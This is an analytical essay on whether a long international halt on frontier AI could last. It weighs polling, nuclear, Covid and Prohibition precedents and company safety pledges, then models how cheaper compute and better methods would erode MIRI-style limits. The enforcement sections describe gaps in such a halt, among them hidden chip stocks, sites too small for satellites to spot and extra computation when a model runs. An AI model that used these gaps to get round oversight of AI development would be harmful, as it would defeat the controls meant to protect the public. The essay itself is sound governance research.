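A long halt would last only if people kept supporting it, or at least tolerating it, after the fear that started it had faded. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but that doesn't show whether they would accept a 20-year halt. Finke also points out that polling is sparse in most countries, although a worldwide halt would depend on those countries too.

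### What Americans say now

Pollsters most often ask about the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a similar share, 64%, from a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view. In other polls this year, the share ranges from half of voters, according to Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), to 71% of Americans in a May poll by YouGov (2026).

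CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Support for a temporary pause is high. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured a pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", while 16% were opposed. That autumn, just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Congress could meet the first condition by passing a law, but the second may be impossible to meet. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the similar results suggest that people responded to the idea of a pause and paid little attention to how it would end.

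Bryson Gillette also found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or should be built only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues appear to cite this figure as support for waiting until superintelligence is demonstrably safe. But 30% of respondents chose "never", so only 34% wanted to wait for proof.

A year later the same firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters, and 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined in the survey as smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The question and the sample had both changed, so the lower figure doesn't show that opposition had fallen.

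In the most informative poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters from online panels chose between pairs of policies in June. One policy was an open-ended halt, which would ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
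| Ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, but most of those people evidently didn't think this required a ban. They may have been too hopeful. The proposed standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and nobody yet knows how to write a standard that guarantees this for superintelligence. Even so, a politician defending a halt would face opponents who promised such guardrails.

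### Why these majorities may be fragile

Polls probably overstate support for stopping AI, because respondents give up nothing by answering. Economists have long known that people say they would pay more than they actually do. John List and Craig Gallet reviewed 29 experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated the amount by a factor of about three on average. Their result concerns prices, not votes, so it doesn't show how far to discount a poll about AI.

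Some pollsters do mention a downside. Gallup found that 80% of adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development even if it meant fewer rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), based on a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, reports that voters chose rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. These results are better evidence than answers to questions that mention no downside. Still, the downsides were abstract and would fall on the country as a whole, and the choice was about rules rather than a halt.

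The harm from a halt could become much more personal. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A parent who supported a halt in 2027 might think differently in 2040 if her child had an illness she believed a better model could cure.

AI also isn't yet a priority for most voters, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). A politician can safely ignore an opinion that 65% of people hold if few of them base their vote on it. This may be changing, since 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

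### How support could wear away

If a halt works, people will see nothing go wrong, and they won't be able to tell whether it prevented a catastrophe or there was never going to be one. A quiet decade under a halt shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger, because it would be expected in either case. But many people would probably conclude that the experts had exaggerated, as many did when the "millennium bug" caused little disruption after engineers had spent years repairing computers.

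Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more stable because people increasingly recognise the danger. They cite expert statements, government actions and polls since 2023, when about 60% of respondents already supported a six-month pause. In their model, governments act on how bad they believe a loss of control would be, so rising fear makes restraint more attractive. If fear declined during a halt because nothing happened, the moratorium would become less stable under the model, even if the real danger hadn't changed.

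Public attention also tends to fade. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. A problem exists before the public notices it, then an event causes alarm and enthusiasm for solving it. People then realise how much they would have to give up to solve it, gradually lose interest, and finally give it only occasional attention. Most proposals for an AI halt belong to the second stage, and a 20-year halt would have to last through the three that follow.

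Concern about AI hasn't followed that path so far. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, including this June's. But new models and incidents have kept AI in the news, and a halt would prevent many of these.

Younger people who don't remember the original alarm would also gradually replace those who do, but this would take a long time to matter. If a halt started today, about 30% of American adults 20 years from now would have turned 18 after it began. If support stayed at 65% among those who were adults at the start but was only 40% among the newcomers, overall support would be about 57% after 20 years. It would still be about 51% after 40 years, when newcomers would make up roughly 55% of adults. Generational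 change could end a narrow majority, but a shock that changed minds across all age groups would do so much faster.

Young voters are less worried about AI than older ones, but they may not stay that way. In June, 41% of voters under 35 told the AI Policy Institute they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. However, Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI have cooled this year after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

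A halt that began today would have to survive five US presidential elections and ten congressional ones in its first 20 years. Investors already expect AI policy to depend on who wins. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% in one day after the Democrats won the midterms in November, as investors worried about closer scrutiny of data centres.

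Party positions can reverse too. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By this August the figures were 44% and 56%, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation, so AI policy isn't yet purely partisan. But if trust in AI depends partly on which party is in power, trust in a halt might too.

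### How a halt could outlast its support

Time may weaken support for a halt, but it could also make the halt harder to remove, because people tend to prefer whatever arrangement they already have. In experiments that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published in 1988, people were more likely to choose an option when it was described as the existing one. At present this bias works against a halt, because companies are already training more powerful models. Ten years into a halt, it would work in favor of keeping the halt, because resuming would be unfamiliar and frightening.

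A halt would also give some people an interest in keeping it. Governments would employ inspectors, fund research institutes and license approved data centres. Companies selling the models the halt still allowed might prefer not to compete with better ones. Downs observed that agencies and programmes created in the alarmed stage often survive after the public has lost interest.

During a halt, the companies most eager to resume might have less money to spend on politics. Two networks of AI industry political committees spent $50.7 million on this year's primaries, according to HR NEWS, drawing on an analysis by The Intercept. They then largely stopped, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Their largest donors included a president of OpenAI and a venture capital firm. Such donors would have less money and fewer reasons to keep lobbying if their investments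 in new models lost most of their value during a halt. The effect would be weaker if companies earned well from existing models and thought they could earn much more once the halt ended.

Falling support wouldn't necessarily end a halt. A majority could come to oppose it mildly while a minority defended it fiercely, and in the United States repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. The halt would then continue because its opponents didn't care enough to end it, but it would be vulnerable to any crisis that suddenly gave them a reason to care.

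### Long restrictions that lost support

#### Switzerland's nuclear votes

Swiss referendums on nuclear power are unusually good evidence of how support for a moratorium changes, because voters were deciding policy rather than answering a poll. In September 1990, four years after Chernobyl, 54.5% voted for a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants. It lapsed in 2000. In May 2003, only 41.6% voted to renew it for another ten years.

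The 2003 proposal was somewhat stricter, since it also required a vote before an old reactor could run for more than 40 years. But voters also voted on a complete phase-out of nuclear power on both dates, and support for that fell by almost the same amount, from 47.1% to 33.7%. In each case the anti-nuclear side lost about 13 percentage points in 13 years. If support for an AI halt started at 64% and fell at that rate, it would drop below half after about 14 years, though two votes are far too few to establish a general rate.

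Support then recovered. In 2017, six years after the Fukushima accident, 58.2% of Swiss voters approved an energy law that banned new nuclear plants. In August 2025 the government proposed lifting that ban. Swiss support for restrictions seems to have changed with accidents and energy worries more than with time. An AI halt might similarly regain support after an incident with a secret project or an existing model, but a halt that prevented all such incidents could not regain support this way.

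#### Germany after 2011

Germans supported their nuclear phase-out for much longer. Clear majorities backed it in 2011, when the government's three-month moratorium led to a law, and for about a decade afterwards. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices soared. In August 2022, only 15% of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD wanted the remaining reactors to close at the end of that year as planned. When the last reactors shut in April 2023, 59% told ARD's pollsters that the decision to leave nuclear power was wrong and 34% that it was right. In a 2025 Innofact poll for the price-comparison site Verivox, 55% favoured returning to nuclear power.

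Adults under 35 were the only age group in ARD's 2023 poll in which more people supported Germany's nuclear phase-out than opposed it, though they were too young to remember Chernobyl. We would expect the opposite if support faded as memories of the accident did. Support also fell too late to save the reactors. Their owners had let staff and fuel run down in preparation for closing, so keeping the plants had become expensive by the time most Germans wanted to. Restarting AI development after a pause could also be expensive if engineers had found other work and factories had stopped making the necessary chips.

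#### Covid rules

During the pandemic, people tired of some restrictions within months. Anna Petherick of Oxford and her colleagues analysed almost 240,000 survey responses collected in 14 countries between March and December 2020. Over that period, people kept their distance from others less but wore masks more. The researchers' explanation is that distancing is demanding and becomes harder to bear with time, while wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit.

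Researchers used mobile-phone data to measure movement in Italy, where regions moved between tiers of Covid restrictions from November 2020. Adherence declined roughly twice as fast under the strictest tier as under the mildest. But in a British study that followed about 50,000 adults through the first two waves, most reported complying at least as well in the second as in the first.

A halt on AI training would require almost nothing of most people from day to day, so it is more like wearing a mask than staying away from friends. On this evidence, people might tolerate it for a long time. But a halt depends mostly on the companies, investors and governments that gave up something valuable, and their position would be very different. The evidence also covers only ten months of a pandemic, so it can't show what would happen over 20 years.

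#### Alcohol in the United States

Prohibition shows how quickly a restriction with overwhelming political support can fail. Congress sent the Eighteenth Amendment to the states in 1917 with two-thirds majorities, 46 of the 48 states ratified it, and the ban took effect in January 1920. Using data on alcohol-related deaths and arrests, the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% within several years.

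In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored the Prohibition amendment, joked that the country was as likely to repeal it as a hummingbird was to carry the Washington Monument to Mars. The country repealed it three years later. Postal polls by the magazine *Literary Digest* found about 20% of respondents in favor of repeal in 1922 and about 74% in 1932. The respondents weren't a representative sample, but when Americans elected delegates to the repeal conventions in 1933, about 73% of the votes were for repeal.

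Several causes had combined by then: smuggling had enriched organised crime, many people ignored the law, and governments in the Depression badly wanted the taxes and jobs that legal alcohol would bring. Opponents of Prohibition could also offer an alternative to the old saloons, and many states replaced the ban with licences or state-run liquor shops. Voters today similarly prefer strict AI standards to a ban.

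Prohibition is relevant to the politics of an AI halt because it shows that even a constitutional amendment gives a policy little protection once a large majority has turned against it. It is a poor guide to how many people would break a halt, because millions of Americans wanted a drink and could easily make or buy one, whereas very few people could train a frontier model.

### Company pledges that lasted less than three years

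AI companies have weakened their own safety promises faster than voters abandoned any of these laws. In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* reports that the company loosened the pledge this February, about two and a half years later, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said it made the change because policymakers now put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety.

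In 2025, according to Rodriguez, OpenAI similarly changed its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. But it said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both companies cited what others were doing as their reason, and neither claimed that the danger had passed. A law could deal with that problem inside one country by binding every company equally. But a government whose foreign rivals seemed to be catching up could use Anthropic's argument almost word for word. The companies could change their policies without a vote, so a law would probably weaken more slowly than their policies did.

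Anthropic hasn't given up on pausing altogether, since it called for a coordinated pause four months after loosening its pledge. Being willing to stop with others is a weaker commitment than its earlier promise to stop alone, but it may be easier to keep.

### Losing support and losing legitimacy

People can stop wanting a law and still accept the government's right to enforce it. German nuclear operators closed their last reactors in April 2023, when a short legal extension ran out, although most of the public disagreed with the phase-out by then. The policy had lost public support but kept its *legitimacy*, meaning that those affected accepted it as a valid decision they ought to obey. By contrast, many Americans stopped seeing Prohibition as legitimate in the 1920s, while repeal still seemed impossible, and bought illegal alcohol.

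People's belief that an authority is legitimate affects their behaviour, apart from any fear of punishment. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in the 1980s and found that those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, whatever they thought of their chances of getting caught. Under an AI halt, the attitudes of engineers and chip suppliers would matter most, because inspectors would rely on them to report secret projects. They would be less likely to do so if they thought the halt had become a fraud.

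An exit condition that nobody can meet probably damages a pause's legitimacy more than its public support. Supporters who wanted a permanent ban would have no reason to complain. Those who agreed to wait for proof of safety might feel cheated, particularly if politicians had called the pause temporary and then kept raising the standard. They would have less reason to feel cheated if scientists had kept finding specific dangers and explained them, because the public could then understand why the condition was still unmet.

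Bryson Gillette's figures give a rough idea of how support might divide. If the 34% who wanted to wait for proof came to believe that it would never arrive, they would have to choose between a permanent ban and accepting some risk. For a ban to keep majority support, about 59% of this group would have to choose it, along with all of the 30% who already said "never". That is possible, but this group had left room for building superintelligence one day, so a ban's supporters shouldn't count on them.

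### What periodic votes would do

Regular renewal votes would address the loss of legitimacy most directly. A government that has to win a vote every five years must explain why the danger remains, and opponents who lose can prepare for the next vote instead of looking for ways around the law. Swiss lawmakers have extended the moratorium on genetically modified crops five times, so its opponents can hardly say that elected representatives had no say in it.

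Each regular vote would also be a chance for the halt to end. If a halt had an 85% chance of surviving each of four independent votes over 20 years, it would have only a 52% chance of surviving all four. The risk could be similar without scheduled votes, since a halt with a 3% chance of repeal each year would have about a 54% chance of lasting 20 years. The difference is mainly in timing, because a vote held soon after a recession or a medical breakthrough elsewhere could end a halt that would have survived a vote a year earlier or later.

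The options voters are given may matter more than when they vote. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that voters would renew the halt by a wide margin if the only alternative were no rules at all. Opponents would therefore propose strict safety standards instead, and the same results suggest that this proposal would beat the halt by about three to one.

Renewal votes would thus be more likely to replace a halt with regulation than to lead to an unrestricted race. This is a strong argument for holding the votes if good standards can make superintelligence safe enough. People who think no such standards exist have reason to fear the votes, because once one replaced the halt with standards, superintelligence might be built before another could restore it.

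## Whether enforcement can keep up as computing gets cheaper

A halt could win every vote and still fail if training a forbidden model became so cheap that inspectors could no longer find everyone able to do it. Because training methods improve, a limit on training compute has to keep falling to prevent capabilities from rising, and each reduction gives inspectors more to monitor. How much their work grows each year depends mainly on how fast methods improve, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

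### The limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity, from any type of chip, equal to that of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

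The chip rule helps enforce the training limit, because sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly to avoid affecting ordinary people.

MIRI's researchers describe these figures as best guesses and set them low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took roughly four and five times as much computing power to train as the limit allows. The newest models took far more. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's Astra probably trained for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If those chips were equivalent to 100,000 H100s and ran for five months at 40% of their rated speed,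 the training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's limit.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer who used no more than 10²⁴ FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months and Astra in under six years, without breaking the agreement.

The chip rule weakens in the same way. If 16 chips can just reach some capability today, a single chip can reach it after *t* years, where

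16 ÷ 3ᵗ = 1, so *t* = ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

If methods improved 3-fold a year, the compute needed would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years (3¹⁰). If they improved only 1.3-fold a year, it would fall about 14-fold in ten years, and the number of chips needed would take about 10.6 years to fall from 16 to one.

Chips also get better for the same price. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) puts the gain from Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in chips, at 32-fold in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, MIRI's half-million-dollar cluster would cost about $16,000 after ten years. If methods also improved 1.3-fold a year, the hardware for the same capability would cost about $1,100, the price of a laptop. If they improved threefold a year, it would cost 26 cents. No trend is sure to last ten years, so the 26 cents is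 not a literal forecast, but even at the slower rate the hardware would be within reach of a household.

### What inspectors would have to find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which part of enforcement would fail first as a violation takes fewer and fewer chips. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips that already exist, follow new ones from the factory to a monitored site, and make sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to become infeasible first. They expect following new chips to stay feasible because so few companies can make them, and supervision to stay feasible because inspectors can watch chips one at a time and, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole site.

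Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them but located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips.

If violating the pause takes 10,000 chips, the world's stock could equip at most about 2,000 sites to do it, treating every chip as an H100. If it takes 16 chips, the maximum is about 1.3 million sites, and if it takes one chip, the maximum is 20 million. The real numbers would be much lower because most chips are in large data centres, but the maximum doubles each time better methods halve the number of chips needed.

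A run like Astra's takes about 100,000 chips today. If the number needed fell threefold each year, it would reach 10,000 after about two years, and inspectors could then no longer count on satellites to find a site able to repeat the run. At 1.3-fold a year, this would take almost nine years. Fithian is more optimistic because chips leave paper trails. Businesses report expensive equipment to tax authorities to claim deductions, and manufacturers keep sales records. Those records should help inspectors long after satellites stop being enough, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

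If governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But even if that search went well, the chips it missed might become more useful as methods improved. Suppose it missed 0.1% of the stock, or about 20,000 chips, and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year. After five years, the survivors could match 2.9 million chips running today's methods if methods had improved threefold a year, or 44,000 if they had improved 1.3-fold a year. The first figure is about 29 times the number of chips Astra took, and the second is less than half that number.

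### Would a halt slow the gains?

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's (2025) criticism that correcting for bias might reduce this total about tenfold, which would mean roughly a doubling each year. A later estimate from Epoch AI is higher, at about sixfold a year, but with wide uncertainty.

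Estimates of "catch-up" progress are higher, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. They measure how quickly the computing power needed to reproduce a capability falls once some developer has reached it. Followers can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models, so it isn't surprising that they improve faster than the leaders. At 16-fold a year, one chip could do the work of MIRI's 16 after a year, and at 60-fold, after eight months.

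Such rates can't continue for long, because after ten years at 60-fold, a run like Astra's would need under 10⁹ operations, which a modern phone can do in about a thousandth of a second. They are also a poor guide to how quickly someone could get beyond Astra during a halt, because there would be no stronger model to copy. But they suggest that today's best models could become cheap to reproduce within a few years, even if the halt worked perfectly.

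Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to think a halt would slow progress. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. The improvements they tested together reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold reduction predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

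The researchers then compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with the networks they replaced. The older design needed about eight times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 models gave transformers a 352-fold advantage. Most of the gain in efficiency therefore seems to have come from an improvement that developers had discovered by 2017, and whose advantage grew as companies trained larger models.

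If budgets stop growing, that source of progress stops too. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow improvements in methods. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise good ideas, because an idea that greatly improves large models may seem to help small ones only a little. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress since 2012 could be only 20-fold at very small scales, or about 1.3-fold a year. The slow case here uses that rate.

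That slow case may understate progress under a halt like MIRI's. It comes from models trained with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, whereas the draft agreement would permit approved runs 100 million times larger. Developers could still test many ideas at that scale if the rules on research let them. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable values, so the 352-fold advantage is extrapolated far beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data or methods introduced after 2023. They estimate a gain of about 2.1-fold a year at the scale of 2023 models. At that rate, work that needs MIRI's 16 chips would need only one after 3.7 years. A halt would probably slow progress below that rate, but nobody has observed AI research under a compute limit, and existing AI systems could speed it up.

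### Lowering the limit every year

The simplest response is to lower the limits as methods improve. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds or the size of permitted chip clusters if waiting would be dangerous. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

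If the council deadlocked, the limit would stay at the same number of operations but become looser in effect every year. The draft has no end date, but the halt could still fade out without anyone deciding to end it. Drafters could avoid this by adding a schedule that cuts the limit each year unless the council votes otherwise.

But a schedule requires a forecast. If the drafters assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate was 1.3-fold, the limit would be about 65 times stricter than intended after five years. The opposite mistake would make it about 65 times too loose. Officials could correct the schedule by training test models every year to measure progress, but they would then be doing some of the research they were trying to contain.

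Lower limits would also affect many more people. If the authorities cut the monitoring threshold by a factor of three each year, it would fall from 10²² to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in ten years. Suppose a good home computer today has a tenth of an H100's speed. Running at full speed, it would reach the new threshold in half an hour, and a computer 32 times faster would reach it in about a minute. Students and small businesses would need permission for routine work. If the authorities instead cut the threshold by a factor of 1.3 each year, reaching it after ten years of cuts would take 85 days on today's home computer and nearly three days on the faster one.

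Scher and colleagues would exempt safe, single-purpose systems, such as self-driving cars. That would mean fewer forbidden projects, but inspectors would still have to check that the exempt projects were what their developers claimed.

Rival governments might not trust such checks. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes alternatives that would require states to give up more. States could let their rivals see everything that ran on their AI chips, or switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they had no power. Switching off would be much easier to verify, but it would end the income from existing models, which most proposals for a halt are designed to protect.

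### Restricting research

Governments could instead try to stop methods from improving. Scher and colleagues reluctantly recommend this, arguing that limiting compute alone would leave the other main source of progress untouched. They warn that if the threefold trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

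Their draft would ban research that makes general AI systems more capable and research that could defeat the agreement's inspections. Training runs above the monitoring threshold could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such work. Governments would interview those researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

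A research ban would apply to tens of thousands of people, far fewer than own the world's computers. If the ban slowed progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, one chip would take eight years longer to match MIRI's 16. The ban could therefore make a longer halt possible without restricting most people's computers.

One leaked idea could undo much of that slowdown. Scher and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. That equals about two years of progress at threefold a year, or seven and a half years at 1.3-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a larger figure, 60-fold, to the same study and put the gain at about 77-fold for models of 2017 size. A 77-fold gain would equal more than 16 years of progress at the slower rate. Someone might also invent a different kind of AI that needs far less compute than current methods, and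 Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not withstand this.

Verifying a research ban by monitoring chips would be intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running automatic filters over all requests to AI systems and all their outputs. Filters could catch someone using an existing model to do forbidden research, but only on monitored chips. Since a model needs relatively few chips to run, inspectors would have to monitor nearly every cluster to be confident of catching violations. The filters would also scan the requests of people using AI legally, which brings a halt closer to the police state that Barnett feared.

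A research ban might also make the exit condition harder to meet. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that researchers could find more efficient methods by studying how existing language models work. They expect researchers to learn enough to build much cheaper AI long before reaching the full understanding needed to align it. But studying existing models is also one of the main ways to do alignment research during a halt. Officials would have to either forbid some of that work or accept that allowing it might make the halt harder to enforce.

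### Restricting chips: the hardwired pause

Chip production is easier to control than the spread of ideas. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* argues that data centres are easy to hide but chip factories are not. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the specialised memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, though one might become feasible if dangerous models came to need only much simpler chips.

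In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would use this bottleneck to stop frontier training for about ten years. This is the plan mentioned earlier to replace chips that can train new models with chips that can only run approved ones. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that the new "inference-only" chips would lack some of the operations that training requires. Until there were enough of the new chips, inspectors would register the old ones and check that nobody was using them for training.

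Inference-only chips would let companies keep selling access to their current models, so using them would cost the industry much less than switching chips off. Some of these chips would have a particular model built into their circuits. Chips like this already exist, but few customers want hardware for a model that will be out of date within months. An article in Mint points out that they would become more attractive if the best model stayed the best for years. But a flaw discovered later might be very hard to repair in a built-in model.

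The pause would still require extensive inspection. According to Mint, it might not last without a thorough count of existing training chips and strict monitoring of factories. The companies that own the approved models could also become monopolists unless regulators stopped them. Holliday and Fithian studied only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause and can each verify that the other has paused. They note that the tools for checking existing chips are still in development. Researchers who needed to train models for science might use internationally governed sites, but these sites would keep some training chips in existence and would also need supervision.

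Whether the pause could last a decade depends heavily on how quickly training becomes more efficient, as the table shows. Its figures are based on a starting point of 100,000 chips for a run like Astra's and the assumption that a dangerous model might need 100 times as much compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips for Astra's run after ten years | Chips for a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
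| 1.3-fold | 7,300 | 730,000 |
| 2.1-fold | 60 | 6,000 |
| 3-fold | 2 | 170 |
| 6-fold | Less than one | Less than one |

If methods improve 1.3-fold a year, inspectors in 2036 could still look for enormous data centres, but at threefold a year they would have to look for hardware that fits in one room. Satellites can reliably find sites with at least 10,000 chips. For the larger run to still need that many after ten years, methods could improve no more than about twofold a year. The claim of a decade is therefore plausible if the pause itself slows research, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest it might, but doubtful if the historical threefold trend continues. Enforcement would also fail sooner if danger began close to Astra's level.

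The hardwired pause would also slow the growth of computing capacity, which Gan's model assumes doubles every six months during a pause. If factories made no more training chips, the capacity available for cheating would grow much more slowly, and it would shrink as owners retired old chips. Gan also finds that doubling the cost of monitoring would make cooperation impossible from the start, so it matters that watching a few factories should be cheaper than searching for thousands of buildings.

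### More computation when a model runs

All these limits are based on the assumption that a model gains its abilities in training. Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models "think" for longer before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the switch to these reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although they cost considerably more to run. A tenfold increase equals about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate and almost nine at the 1.3-fold rate.

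MIRI's thresholds do not count the computation used to run a finished model, and its research restrictions exempt techniques such as better prompting, which leave the model unchanged. Someone could therefore get better results from a permitted model every year by running it for longer on cheaper chips. If every tenfold increase in running time were worth a threefold increase in training compute, chips that provided 32 times as much computation per dollar would improve results as much as a roughly fivefold increase in training compute, for the same spending on running the model.

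Inference-only chips could make this effect stronger, because they are built to run models cheaply. They would stop anyone from feeding the results back into a new model, so, as Holliday points out, recursive self-improvement through training would not be feasible on them. But an existing model could still work for months on a hard problem, including how to train models more efficiently.

Nobody knows how much more capable a trained model can become when it is given more computation to run. If the gains level off quickly, regulators could ignore them. Otherwise they would have to limit how much computation customers may use on one task, or refuse to approve the strongest existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control its use as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. They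 see this as a reason to halt before anyone trains such a model. Developers have trained much more capable models since that draft was written in November 2025, so a halt that began now would probably need some of those measures.

### When monitoring reaches ordinary computers

Halting the production of AI chips would not stop home computers from improving. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* presents this as an advantage. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, governments could prevent new AI facilities "with minimal impact on consumer hardware". Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis and say further research should establish whether such chips could be used for violations.

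The next table estimates when a home computer could match the speed of various larger machines. It again assumes that a good home computer today is a tenth as fast as an H100, and that home computers' speed grows 1.4-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | MIRI's 16-chip cluster | Astra's training run | A run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 8 years | 23 years | 30 years |
| 2.1-fold | 5 years | 13 years | 17 years |
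| 3-fold | 4 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 6-fold | 2 years | 6 years | 9 years |

The column for MIRI's cluster shows how long governments could maintain the draft's full safety margin without watching homes. MIRI set the limit low on purpose, so a home computer that exceeded it would not necessarily be dangerous. The other columns are closer to the point where someone could build a dangerous model at home. In those columns, making the run 100 times larger adds only three to seven years, so the rate of progress matters much more than the exact level at which danger begins.

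The estimates count only arithmetic, so their dates for when home computers become capable are probably too early. Large models also need a lot of memory, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, far more than a home computer's graphics card. A sudden discovery could instead make capable home computers arrive sooner.

Freezing consumer chips as well would add a lot of time if methods improved slowly and little if they improved fast. For the run 100 times larger than Astra's, the freeze would extend the time from 30 years to 70 at a 1.3-fold gain, but only from 13 years to 17 at threefold. It would also mean forbidding better laptops and games consoles. A research ban that worked would make the larger difference. Slowing progress from threefold to 1.3-fold would extend the time from 13 years to 30 without restricting consumer chips, but governments would have to supervise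 researchers and their publications.

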